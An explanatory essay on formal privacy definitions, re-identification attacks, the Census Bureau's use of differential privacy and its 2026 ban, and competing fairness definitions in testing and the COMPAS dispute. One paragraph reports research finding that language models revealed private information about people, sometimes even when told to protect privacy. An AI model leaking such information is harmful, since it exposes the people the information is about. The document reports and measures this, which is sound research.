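All three definitions apply to one table at a time. Suppose a second hospital publishes a 6-anonymous table in which the six patients under 35 have AIDS (one), flu (one), tuberculosis (two) and cancer (two). Alice is 28, and her employer knows that she recently visited both hospitals about the same illness. AIDS is the only condition that both tables list for her age group, so the employer learns her diagnosis.

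Ganta and colleagues tested this composition attack on two census databases. They drew two samples from each, with 5,000 people appearing in both, anonymised the samples separately with k = 5, and treated occupation as the secret. They assumed the attacker could tell which group each person was in. Comparing the two anonymised samples revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in one database and about 60% in the other, which listed many more occupations. The attack also worked, though less well, against l-diversity and t-closeness.

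They did not consider this a flaw in the definitions, whose designers had never meant them to cover several independent tables. But a hospital can't know what every other organisation will publish about its patients, so a definition that protects patients only when a single table is published is hard to use safely.

Defenders of k-anonymity also argued that the famous failures involved badly prepared data, and that experts could judge which attributes outsiders might know. If in doubt, a publisher could treat every attribute as part of the quasi-identifier, so that nobody would have to guess. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, showed that even this may not be enough.

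Cohen's first attack exploits publishers' desire to blur the data as little as possible. Suppose two records in a 2-anonymous table match, and the software has hidden whether each person is over 65. If both were over 65, or neither was, the software could have shown this and the records would still have matched. A reader who knows that the software hides no more than it must can infer that exactly one of them is over 65. Cohen proved that, for some kinds of data, this reasoning almost certainly narrows down at least three-eighths of the attributes in a fixed fraction of the records.

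The theorem shows that the protection depends on an assumption about the data that nobody had stated. It doesn't show that typical tables are this vulnerable, because it covers only data and blurring rules that Cohen constructed to prove it. The same attack applies to l-diversity and t-closeness, which reduce to k-anonymity when every attribute is part of the quasi-identifier.

Cohen's other attack used real data. Harvard and MIT had published the records of 476,532 students on their online learning platform, edX, after specialists made the records 5-anonymous to comply with a US student privacy law. The specialists used 17 quasi-identifiers and protected each one separately. One was the list of courses a student took, and each of the others combined basic personal details with the student's activity in a single course. Cohen found that 33,925 students (7.1%) were unique when all 17 were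 combined.

An employer could exploit this, because job applicants list the courses they passed but seldom the ones they failed. Cohen paid $119.95 for a month's subscription to a LinkedIn search tool, looked for 135 of the students and identified three, each of whom had failed to complete a course. An ethics board did not let him contact them to confirm the matches, which he estimated were 90–95% likely to be correct. Three is a small number, but he had searched for only a few of the students at risk.

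The edX table did not meet its own standard of 5-anonymity, since 245 students had a unique list of courses. Cohen suspects that the specialists first made the course lists 5-anonymous and then deleted records to protect the other quasi-identifiers, leaving some students without enough matches.

### Judging the procedure instead of the table

k-anonymity, l-diversity and t-closeness all test the published table and ignore the procedure that produced it. *Differential Privacy Fundamentals* (2021), a set of course notes, identifies this as their underlying fault. In Cohen's example, the two hidden ages reveal little if the software hides entries at random, but they reveal that exactly one person is over 65 if it hides only what it must. The table is the same in both cases, so no test of the table alone can distinguish them. Cryptographers likewise assess a cipher by how it encrypts messages,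 since a single encrypted message doesn't show whether the cipher is secure.

In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a definition that applies to the procedure. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 0 the results cannot depend on the data, and at ε = 0.1 one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) explains that the procedure has to involve chance, because one that always gives the same result for the same data can't satisfy the definition except in trivial cases, such as when it ignores the data.

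The simplest example is randomised response, which Stanley Warner invented in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have evaded tax. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A tax evader therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4 and an honest taxpayer with probability 1/4, so a "yes" is three times as likely from an evader. Likewise, a "no" is three times as likely from an honest taxpayer. The survey is therefore differentially private with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

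An investigator who thought someone was 10% likely to be an evader would raise this to 25% after hearing "yes", which is far from proof. But the survey gives a good estimate for the whole group. If a share p of the people are evaders, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 4,000 of 10,000 people say "yes", p is about 30%, with a typical error of less than one percentage point.

A hospital can publish much more accurate figures when people trust it with their true records. One patient changes the number of cancer cases by at most 1, so the hospital can count the cases exactly and add a little noise to the total. *Differential Privacy* (Danger, 2022) describes the usual method, which draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, a bell-like curve with a sharp peak. At ε = ln 3, the published number is typically off by about one.

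Differential privacy has two properties that the earlier definitions lacked. First, nobody can weaken the guarantee by processing the result further without access to the original data. Any conclusion drawn from the result corresponds to a set of possible results, and the definition already limits how much one person's record can change the probability of every such set. The publisher can therefore delete rows or draw charts, and an attacker can analyze the result in any way, without raising epsilon.

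The other property is composition. If one procedure has epsilon ε₁ and a second has ε₂, publishing both results is differentially private with an epsilon of at most ε₁ + ε₂. Suppose the same person answers the survey twice, with fresh coin flips, and says "yes" both times. An evader is 3 × 3 = 9 times as likely as an honest taxpayer to answer this way, so an investigator who started at 50% is now 90% sure. After five "yes" answers, the investigator is 99.6% sure. Privacy still weakens with repeated use, but the publisher can calculate the rate in advance. Two hospitals that each publish with ε = 0.5 together expose Alice to at most ε = 1, even if they don't coordinate.

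The definition allows the insurer to raise Mary's premiums. In the course notes' formulation, it guarantees that an attacker reaches almost the same conclusions about a person whether or not that person's data were used. This holds whatever the attacker already knows. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) considers an attacker who knows everything in a database except whether one woman has cancer. The attacker's odds of guessing correctly are at most e^ε times what they would be if some other record had replaced hers.

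If the definition limited the difference between the two probabilities to a small number δ, instead of limiting their ratio, it would still allow a procedure to publish some people's complete records. *Differential Privacy Fundamentals* shows this with a counterexample called "name and shame", a procedure that goes through a database and publishes each person's complete record with probability 1/1,000. One person's data change the probability of any result by at most 0.001, so the procedure satisfies the weaker definition with δ = 0.001. But in a database of a million people, it publishes the records of about a thousand. Limiting the ratio rules this procedure out, because a result that contains Alice's true record has a positive probability if she is in the database and zero probability if a different record replaces hers.

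### Problems with differential privacy

The definition sets no limit on epsilon, so a procedure can satisfy it and give almost no protection. Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees*, calculate that at ε = 10 an attacker may learn a secret yes-or-no fact with 99.995% accuracy in the worst case. In a randomised-response survey with this epsilon, people would lie only about once in 22,000 answers. Few would call such a survey private, but it satisfies the definition. The theory suggests keeping epsilon at 1 or below, but Ghazi and colleagues report that organisations commonly use 10 or more.

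Large values of ε are partly defensible because real attackers usually know less than the definition assumes, and because the total may be spread over many facts. If a procedure protects ten unrelated answers separately with ε = 1 each, the whole record has ε = 10, but someone who wants only one answer gains no more than ε = 1 allows. Ghazi and colleagues recommend reporting ε for each attribute alongside the total. This defence depends on the procedure, so a reader who knows only that ε = 10 can't tell whether it applies.

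People also disagree about whether inferences like the insurer's violate privacy. Dalenius's definition counts them as disclosures, but differential privacy doesn't. The course notes argue that the change in the insurer's beliefs can hardly breach anyone's privacy, because it comes from a fact about human biology. *Toward a Principled Framework for Disclosure Avoidance* (2025) observes that statistical agencies exist to inform inferences about society, and that many US confidentiality laws protect the information in a person's own response. It would count inferences as disclosures only if they erode this confidentiality. These are good reasons for letting researchers publish the study, but Mary may still object to what her insurer does with it. Noise that preserves the finding wouldn't help her, but a law on insurance pricing could.

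Inferences that depend on a few related people are harder to dismiss. Wu, Xia and He (2017), in *Information Theory of Data Privacy*, imagine an old man whose 100 descendants join a genetic database. Their genes reveal a great deal about his, whether or not he joins. If the procedure has ε = 0.1, the limit on what it reveals about the whole family is 100 × 0.1 = 10. Because the relatives' data are so closely linked, the limit for the old man alone can be nearly as weak. Defenders can reply that the definition guarantees only a limit on the effect of his own record. Wu and colleagues accept that he may have no legal complaint about other people's data, but say he could still fear the result.

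Some proposed definitions limit what a publication reveals about each person by assuming that attackers are uncertain about at least a minimum amount of the database. This assumption is plausible for a large database, but it shares a weakness with k-anonymity, which also relied on guesses about what outsiders know. Danger reports that such definitions are not used in practice, because nobody can guarantee that an attacker's knowledge is limited.

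Damien Desfontaines and Balázs Pejó catalogued about 225 variants of differential privacy and sorted them into seven groups by the part of the definition they alter. The best-known variant adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality, which makes many calculations easier but permits "name and shame" again if δ is too large. Researchers therefore advise publishers to keep δ far below 1/n for a database of n people. Another variant, for social networks, protects each friendship instead of each person, so it can hide whether Alice knows Bob but may still reveal that Alice has 500 friends.

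Most variants of differential privacy keep the original definition's comparison of two similar databases, but change what counts as similar or how to measure the difference in results. The number of variants therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the original failed. Ghazi and colleagues say that the only relaxation to come into widespread use is choosing a larger epsilon.

### Privacy as appropriate flow

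Even a perfect guarantee about statistics would leave out much of what people mean by privacy. The Computing Community Consortium's *Towards a Privacy Research Roadmap for the Computing Community* (2016) states that privacy has no single agreed definition, because the word covers several distinct concerns. The policy goals it lists include respect for the context in which people gave their information.

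The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed this idea in 2004 under the name contextual integrity. She defined privacy as the flow of information according to the norms of the setting it came from. A description of a flow specifies the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about their depression expects the doctor to tell a specialist when treatment requires it. If the doctor gave the same information to the patient's employer, that would break the norms of medicine.

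A practice can satisfy differential privacy and violate contextual integrity, or the reverse. A company that secretly collected its employees' medical histories and published only differentially private totals would meet the formal definition but violate the norms. A doctor's letter to a specialist names the patient and includes no noise, so it isn't differentially private, but it follows the norms of medical care. Nissenbaum's account therefore matches the everyday concept in more cases, but it is less exact because someone has to supply the norms. In 2006 Nissenbaum and three computer scientists devised a formal logic for writing such norms and used it to express parts of US privacy law, but the logic cannot determine which norms are right.

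Contextual integrity suits AI assistants, which often handle information about named people and have to decide whom to tell. In 2023 Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues tested language models on short scenarios based on this idea. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, revealed private information in 39% of the cases where people would have withheld it, and ChatGPT did so in 57%. In 2024 Yijia Shao and colleagues found that GPT-4 was almost always right when asked what was proper to share. But when it did tasks such as writing an email for a user, it leaked sensitive information about 26% of the time, even when told to protect privacy. Those models are now old, but the method can still show when a model reveals information to the wrong person. Differential privacy could not show this, because the mistake does not involve publishing a statistic.

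### A formula for a legal term

Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim tried to define "singling out", a term from European law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data, and it mentions singling out as one way of identifying a person. Cohen and Nissim first considered a definition in which an attacker singles someone out by giving a description that fits exactly one record in the database. This definition is too broad, because an attacker could meet it without looking at any published data. In a database of 365 people, for example, the description "born on 15 March" has about a 37% chance of fitting exactly one person.

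They therefore required the description to be so specific that it would almost never fit anyone in the database by chance. A procedure fails their test if an attacker who sees its result can, with more than negligible probability, produce such a description that fits exactly one record. Cohen restates the test and explains why many k-anonymous tables fail it. Suppose a table describes a group of five people in such detail that almost nobody else in the population fits, but gives only their years of birth. The attacker adds the condition "and born in the first 73 days of the year", which is true of about one person in five. The full description then fits exactly one of the five with a probability of about 41%. Cohen's later attack on minimally blurred tables is stronger and can single out many people at once with near certainty.

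European data protection authorities had advised in 2014 that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out, but were less sure about differential privacy. Cohen and Nissim reached the opposite conclusion and proved that differential privacy, with a suitably small epsilon, passes their test. A lawyer could object that the GDPR considers only the means someone is reasonably likely to use, while the test allows any attacker. Cohen and Nissim use the test only to show that a procedure fails to anonymise data. They do not claim that passing is enough, because the law also recognises other ways of identifying people, such as linking records from different sources.

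## What happened when a government adopted differential privacy?

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to protect the detailed results of the 2020 census, which was the first national census protected this way. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned differential privacy and most other methods that randomly alter published statistics.

### Swapping, and the attack on it

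Federal law forbids the Bureau to publish anything that would let readers identify a person's answers. From 1990 to 2010 the Bureau relied mainly on swapping. It chose households that stood out from their neighbours, such as the only Korean family in a village, and exchanged their records with those of households elsewhere in the state. In 2010 it swapped only households with the same number of adults and the same number of children, so swapping didn't change the total population or the number of adults in any census block, the smallest area for which the Bureau publishes figures. The Bureau kept the proportion of swapped households secret, so nobody outside it could tell how much error the method caused.

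The Bureau left most households' records unchanged and assumed that publishing only totals would protect them. But readers can sometimes work out individual records from the totals. Suppose a block has two residents. One table shows a white man and an Asian woman, and another shows a man aged 65 or 66 and a woman aged 30 to 34. A reader who combines the tables learns that the man aged 65 or 66 is white and the woman aged 30 to 34 is Asian.

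Bureau researchers tried this on the whole country. They used about six billion of the published 2010 counts to reconstruct a record of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each of 308.7 million people. 46% of these records matched the confidential ones exactly, and 71% matched if the age could be off by a year. The researchers then attached names to 138 million records by finding people with the same block, sex and age in commercial databases. They checked these matches against the confidential data and confirmed 52 million (17% of the population). An attacker who started with accurate names and ages could have identified up to 179 million people (58%).

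Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper of the University of Minnesota objected in 2022 that the Bureau hadn't checked how many matches to expect by chance. They compared this to running a clinical trial without a control group. They invented people of random age and sex and assigned them to blocks, and about 53% matched the age and sex of someone who lived there. When they also gave each invented person the block's most common race and ethnicity, about 41% matched on all four, not far below the Bureau's 46%.

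As with Mary's insurer, a correct inference need not come from the person's own data. In a block where nearly everyone is white, anyone can guess that a particular resident is white. A better test uses people about whom the obvious guess would be wrong. John Abowd, who had been the Bureau's chief scientist, and colleagues reported one in 2023. An attacker could verify, using published tables alone, that the reconstruction was perfect in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people. In those blocks, the attack inferred race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy for 3.4 million people who differed from the most common group around them. Guessing the most common group would have been wrong for all of them, so this seems to answer the objection about chance, but only for about 1% of the population, compared with 17% in the Bureau's original claim.

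### Noise, then adjustment

The Bureau had already used a variant of differential privacy since 2008 for an online map of where people live and work. According to Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the Bureau tried several replacements for swapping. It chose differential privacy because that kept the statistics most useful among the methods that prevented the attack.

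The 2020 system starts with true counts for the nation, states, counties, smaller areas and blocks. It adds random noise from a bell-shaped distribution to nearly all of them but keeps a few exact, including each state's total population, which determines its seats in Congress.

The noisy counts are inconsistent, so a second stage adjusts them, starting with the nation and working down to smaller areas. Suppose the figure for a county is 102 and the noisy figures for its three towns are 61, 44 and −2. The towns add up to 103, and no town can have −2 residents. The system looks for the nearest whole numbers that aren't negative and add up to 102, such as 60, 42 and 0. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the adjustment uses only the noisy figures and the few exact ones that the Bureau publishes anyway. But it biases the counts. Removing negative numbers raises the smallest counts on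 average, and since the total is fixed, larger counts must fall.

For a fixed epsilon, making one table more accurate makes another less accurate. In the Census Bureau's example, if the number of people aged 37 in a neighbourhood gets less noise, other figures must get more.

### What an epsilon of 19.61 permits

In June 2021 the Bureau set epsilon at 19.61 for the redistricting file, which contains the block-level counts that states use to draw voting districts. Data on people accounted for 17.14 and data on housing for 2.47. The guarantee was the relaxed kind, with a δ of one in ten billion.

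With ε = 17.14, one person's record could make a result e^17.14, or about 28 million, times as likely. An attacker who initially thought a claim about that person had a one-in-a-million chance of being true could become 96.5% sure of it. With ε = 1, the same attacker could raise that chance to at most about three in a million.

Epsilon roughly describes the luckiest result an attacker could get, which is more alarming than the average result. If an attacker knew everyone else's record and had narrowed one person's down to two equally likely possibilities, the best possible attack on data protected with the Bureau's type of noise and its budget for data on people would guess right at most about 87% of the time. Real attackers know much less, and Abowd and colleagues found that the 2020 system did defend against their reconstruction attack. The protection was therefore considerable in practice,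 but the evidence for it comes from tests and the shape of the noise rather than from the epsilon of 17, which is not reassuring by itself.

The formula also didn't determine which epsilon the Bureau should choose. A test file released in April 2021 had used 12.2, and the Bureau raised the figure after data users complained about errors. The confidentiality law doesn't specify a number. In 2019, Abowd and the economist Ian Schmutte had proposed treating the decision as a social choice, adding accuracy until its benefit to the public no longer exceeds the harm from lost privacy. This clarifies the question, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy and privacy are worth. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance (DAO 216-26)* (2026) quotes the American Statistical Association's view that the size of the budget is "both a policy and social question".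 Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, complains that Bureau staff had long presented epsilon as a technical matter.

Companies have chosen values that look smaller. In 2017 Apple reported that iPhones sent it data on emoji use with ε = 4, and Google used 2.64 for its reports on people's movements during the COVID-19 pandemic. But both figures were per day. If the same person contributes every day, Apple's emoji total passes the Bureau's 19.61 on the fifth day, and Google's total passes it on the eighth. In 2017 Jun Tang and colleagues examined Apple's software and calculated that a Mac could use up to 16 a day across all its reports. Apple's phones add the noise before sending anything, so users needn't trust Apple with their true data, whereas the Bureau holds everyone's real answers. Two epsilons therefore can't be compared without knowing what each covers and who sees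 the original records.

### Errors, objections and lawsuits

The New York Times reported in 2022 that census data listed 14 people as living in a Chicago block that consisted entirely of a bend in the river. The Census Bureau had warned users to combine blocks rather than rely on single ones, so that the random errors would largely cancel. For areas of 500 people or more, it had aimed to keep the published share of the largest racial or ethnic group within five percentage points of the share in the original count at least 95% of the time.

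Errors that don't cancel are more serious. In 2021 Christopher Kenny and colleagues found that the April test file tended to undercount racially or politically mixed precincts. The Bureau then raised epsilon and revised the system. Kenny and colleagues later found that the final method was about as accurate as swapping. Both methods' errors were generally no larger than those from other sources, but they could be substantial in places with few people. Other errors in the census are large. For example, the Bureau's follow-up survey estimated that the 2020 census missed about 5% of Hispanic residents on balance.

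Some demographers objected to the whole approach. Ruggles and colleagues argued in 2019 that the law forbids revealing who gave an answer, while differential privacy also restricts what a table reveals about characteristics that nobody has linked to a name. The Bureau replied that anyone with a commercial database can supply the names. Both points have some force, because reconstructing a record doesn't identify anyone but is most of the effort needed to identify someone. PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census* describes research on how someone could identify transgender teenagers by linking records across two censuses by neighbourhood and age and noticing that the reported sex had changed.

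Alabama sued in March 2021, arguing that deliberately altered figures were not the population counts that federal law entitles states to receive. That June, a three-judge court refused to block the new system. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* reports that the state eventually dropped the case and that mapmakers across the country used the noisy data.

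In 2022 the political scientist Justin Phillips sued for the noisy counts from before adjustment, which researchers needed to separate the effect of the noise from that of the adjustment. The Bureau published them the following year. In 2025 America First Legal, a conservative law group, challenged the 2020 system and asked for new census results. A court ruled that the group had sued too late. Its refiled case, which is ongoing, challenges a different statistical technique.

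### The order of 4 June 2026

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26, 2026) covers statistics published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It states that "any use of noise infusion is inconsistent with the Department's policies". The agencies must prefer coarsening (giving less detail, such as by rounding figures or merging areas). They may use suppression (withholding figures) only as a last resort, if a law prohibits coarsening or if coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability. Before each product's release, the agency's director and the department's lawyers must evaluate the laws that apply to it. The order doesn't override any law, so the duty of confidentiality remains.

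The order defines noise infusion as "adding random values, or noise, to certain entries" of a dataset. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* counts data swapping and synthetic data as noise infusion, though an older Department of Commerce list gave all three as separate techniques. Read literally, the order's definition might not cover swapping, which exchanges real values. According to Hart, Michael Lachanski, a deputy director, explained that swapping changes the values in protected records and that the Bureau and much of the academic literature had already classified it as noise infusion.

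Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026), in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, add that the Bureau's leaders also consider formally private methods, including differential privacy, to be banned. Some random methods are still permitted because they leave individual records intact. One is probabilistic rounding, which might round 7 to 10 with 70% probability and to 0 otherwise. The Bureau must approve it separately for each product and can't use it for the 2030 census.

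In effect, the Bureau has to return to the kind of tools used for achieving k-anonymity, and those tools can't satisfy differential privacy when applied by fixed rules.

The department's main reason was public trust. Its spokesperson told NPR, in the story that Michigan Public carried, that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in its statistics, but did not respond when asked for examples. The Bureau says that the order addresses concerns about accuracy. The Data Foundation sets out a reasonable argument that a noisy figure looks exact but is slightly wrong, whereas a coarsened figure is true but less detailed and a suppressed one is visibly missing.

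Statisticians reply that a true figure can still be less informative. *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026), from the Association of Public Data Users, argues that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding. For example, rounding a count of 37 to the nearest 50 produces an error of 13, while noise might change it by only two or three. Suppressing one figure also tends to require suppressing others. If four towns in a county have 40, 25, 9 and 2 Asian residents and the Bureau hides the 2, anyone who knows the county's total of 76 can recover it by subtraction. The Bureau therefore has to hide another town's figure or the total as well.

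In PAA's *Statement on Commerce’s Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), five population and statistical organisations predicted less privacy, less usable data or both. They also objected that the department had bypassed expert review and public comment. Bureau leaders defended the order at a statistics conference in August, saying that the balance between accuracy and confidentiality is a matter of policy. Jarosz and colleagues report that at least three audience members accepted this but said that choosing the method is a technical decision. That distinction seems only partly right to me, because banning a method also limits which balances an agency can reach.

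### Effects on data releases

The first visible effect was on the American Community Survey, which covers about 3.5 million households a year and had relied on methods such as swapping and synthetic data. On 4 August the Bureau postponed the survey's 2025 one-year estimates indefinitely. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, blamed the order and asked the Secretary of Commerce to resolve the problem. The estimates came out on 29 October, and CTData (2026) describes them as the survey's first release under the new policy.

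The one-year estimates cover only places with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a simpler set of tables, so they reveal little about what small communities will lose. The five-year estimates will be more informative because they cover much smaller places. The Census Bureau (2026) announced on 4 December that it was working towards publishing them in January 2027. But they will combine four years of data protected by the old methods with one year under the new rules, and the Bureau doesn't expect the survey to comply fully until 2029.

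Accounts of the August conference differ on how much data will disappear. Hart reports assurances that the Bureau would not discontinue any product. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), which relied on attendees' notes, reports that officials confirmed the Bureau would withdraw entire data sets. Both accounts could be accurate if the Bureau keeps a product but removes some of its tables.

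Most economic indicators already use suppression and won't be affected. The Bureau is looking for alternatives for County Business Patterns, its local counts of businesses and jobs. Its statistics on workers and employers will keep their noise for now, because agreements with about a dozen states require it.

The 2030 census is the hardest case. The last redistricting file without noise was for 1980. Jarosz and colleagues note that it had less detail on race, no counts of the voting-age population, and block-level figures for only some areas. Abowd told NPR that most political mapmakers would probably find heavily coarsened data unusable. The Bureau plans to publish test data in mid-2027. A later administration could revoke the order before the census. Jarosz and colleagues also report that leaked planning documents cite the order as a reason to drop questions on race and ethnicity. Bureau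 officials denied that the policy had political aims.

### The definition and its reception

The ban is not a counterexample to differential privacy, because the department did not claim that the 2020 tables had exposed anyone or that the mathematical guarantee had failed. The residents recorded in the Chicago River are not a counterexample either, because the definition limits what a table reveals about individuals and does not guarantee accuracy. The episode does support the theorists' warning about large values of epsilon.

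The dispute over trust had more to do with how visible the errors were than with how large they were. The Bureau had used swapping to alter census data for three decades. The resulting errors were similar in size but drew little protest because users couldn't see them. Differential privacy let the Bureau publish its method and the amount of noise, which Desfontaines thinks made the inaccuracies impossible to ignore. In 2022, danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy argued that the controversy upset a widespread belief that census figures are simply facts, when the Bureau has always had to estimate and correct them.

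The Bureau's leaders say their interpretation of the confidentiality law has not changed, and that publishing data from which someone could reconstruct and identify individual answers is still unacceptable. Without differential privacy, however, they can no longer add up the privacy loss from successive releases. Hart lists the method that will replace this accounting among the Bureau's unanswered questions.

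## Why do the definitions of fairness contradict one another?

Many formal definitions of fairness apply to systems that predict something about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Most of these definitions require some statistic to be the same for different groups, such as men and women. They contradict one another because the predicted outcome is often more common in one group than in another, and equalising one statistic then usually makes another unequal. Psychologists discovered this in the 1970s while studying admission and hiring tests. Computer scientists rediscovered it in 2016, during a dispute over software that American courts use.

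### Fair tests, 1966–1976

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned racial discrimination by larger American employers and by universities that receive federal money. This raised the question of whether their tests discriminated. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) recounts how researchers tried to answer it with formulas.

T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, proposed the first formula in 1966. It predicts college grades from test scores, using a line fitted to past students' results. The test is biased if the line consistently predicts grades that are too high or too low for members of some group. Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges and found little evidence of bias against black students. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for black students than they went on to earn.

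Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test can meet Cleary's condition and still produce very different errors in two groups. He proposed that a college admit people from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed. If 50% of one group and 30% of another would succeed, their admission rates should also be in the ratio 50 to 30.

Nancy Cole, in *Bias in Selection*, proposed that applicants who would succeed should have the same chance of admission regardless of group. Cole compared the rules on an invented college with 100 places, 100 minority applicants and 400 majority applicants. Minority applicants score one standard deviation lower on the test on average, and 31% of them would succeed, compared with 50% of majority applicants. One line predicts grades from test scores equally well for both groups, so the test is unbiased by Cleary's definition.

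| Rule | Minority applicants admitted | Majority applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted grades (Cleary) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| In proportion to success (Thorndike) | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Equal chance for those who would succeed (Cole) | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Predicted grades plus a bonus for the minority (Darlington) | 20% | 20% |

Under Cleary's rule, an applicant who would succeed has about a 10% chance of admission if they belong to the minority group and a 37% chance if they belong to the majority. Cole's rule gives both a 32% chance. But then about 60% of the minority students admitted would succeed, compared with 77% of the majority students, so the college is accepting minority applicants on weaker evidence. Cole thought the college, which chose the test, should bear this burden rather than the applicants. In another of her examples, the test predicts poorly for the minority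 group, and Cleary's rule admits none of its members even though 16% of them could succeed.

Richard Darlington showed in 1971 how these ideas were related. He expressed each as a limit on the correlation between group membership and test score. Suppose that group membership has a correlation of 0.2 with college grades, and test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with grades. The fair correlation between group and test score is then

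- 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 by Cleary's definition,
- 0.2 by Thorndike's,
- 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 by a third definition, which Cole's rule satisfies, and
- 0 by a fourth, which requires test scores to be unrelated to group.

The first three agree only if the test predicts grades perfectly or the groups earn equal grades. Darlington rejected all four. He thought a college should decide openly how much it values admitting members of a group and add a corresponding bonus to their predicted grades. The bonus in Cole's example is half a standard deviation.

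In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick found that some of the rules also contradict themselves when restated in terms of rejections and failures. Suppose that 50% of one group and 30% of another would succeed, and a college admits 25% of the first and 15% of the second. This is fair under Thorndike's rule, because in each group the college admits half as many people as would succeed. But one could just as well require rejections to be in proportion to failures. The college rejects 75% of the first group, of whom 50% would fail, and 85% of the second, of whom 70% would fail. That is 1.5 rejections per failure in the first group and 1.2 in the second, so under the restated rule the same decisions are unfair to the first group.

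*A Note on the Determination of “Acceptable” Performance in Thorndike’s Standard* proposes avoiding this paradox by defining success so that exactly as many applicants would succeed as there are places. It also proves that, under the usual assumptions about how scores are distributed, someone free to choose the pass mark can make any gap in admission rates satisfy Thorndike's rule.

Research on such formulas nearly stopped after 1976. Petersen and Novick thought the formulas hid the real problem, which was to find a rational basis for helping disadvantaged applicants. They recommended stating the value of each outcome and choosing the policy with the highest expected value. Robert Linn likewise complained that each formula relied on unstated values. In *A comparison of three models for determining test fairness*, Lewis (1978) ran simulations for the Federal Aviation Administration. Three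 of the models identified fair tests equally well, and Lewis concluded that the choice among them was subjective. In 2001 Cole and Michael Zieky wrote that the field had never agreed on how to decide whether a test is fair.

Two narrower definitions survived. Cleary's is still widely accepted among psychologists as a definition of test bias, according to *Educational Measurement* (2006), which treats fairness as a broader matter that also involves law, ethics and politics. Under the other definition, a single question is suspect if people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. Test designers still use this definition to find questions to examine or remove. It probably lasted because they can check it with the test's own scores, without deciding whom a college should admit.

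### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, on a scale from 1 to 10. Judges in several US states have seen its scores when deciding, for example, whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years.

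COMPAS had wrongly flagged 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not. It missed 48% of the white defendants who reoffended, compared with 28% of the black defendants who did. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against black people.

Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, replied that a score meant the same thing for both groups. Among the defendants the program flagged, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. If the company had used a lower threshold for white defendants, a judge would have had to interpret the same warning differently depending on the defendant's race.

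Both sides had calculated correctly from the same records. ProPublica started with the people who did not reoffend and asked how many of them the program had flagged. Northpointe started with the people it had flagged and asked how many reoffended. The base rates were different, since 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants faced a new charge. (A new charge isn't the same as a new crime, so part of this difference may reflect whom the police choose to arrest.)

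### The definitions

Let A be a person's group, Y the true outcome (1 if the person reoffends, 0 if not), Ŷ the prediction (1 if the system flags the person) and S a score between 0 and 1. Most of the debate has concerned four conditions:

- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group a. The system flags the same share of each group.
- Equalized odds: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) is the same for every group, both for y = 1 and for y = 0. For y = 1 this is the detection rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the system flags. For y = 0 it is the classifier's false-positive rate.
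- Predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a), called the predictive value, is the same for every group. A flag is equally reliable for each.
- Calibration: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s for every score s and every group. Of the people who score 0.7, 70% in each group have the outcome.

ProPublica complained that COMPAS violated equalized odds, and Northpointe replied that it satisfied predictive parity, at least approximately. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro coined the name "equalized odds" in 2016, but Petersen and Novick had described the same condition 40 years earlier. Hutchinson and Mitchell also match equal detection rates to Cole's rule, and predictive parity to a condition Linn described in 1973.

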